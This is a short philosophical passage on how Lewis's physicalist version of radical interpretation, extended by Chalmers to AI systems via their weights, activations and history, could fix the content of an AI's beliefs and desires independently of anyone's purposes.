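Lewis's approach suggests a way to use charity without making content depend on anyone's purposes. Davidson's interpreter has only a person's behaviour as evidence, but Lewis's knows all the physical facts about the person and works out the beliefs and desires from those. Chalmers proposes an equivalent for AI systems, starting from the weights, the activations, the system's history and the relevant facts about its environment. The advice about errors then constrains the solution. If an overseer and a polling company applied the same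 principles to the same facts, they should arrive at the same content, or find it indeterminate in the same places.
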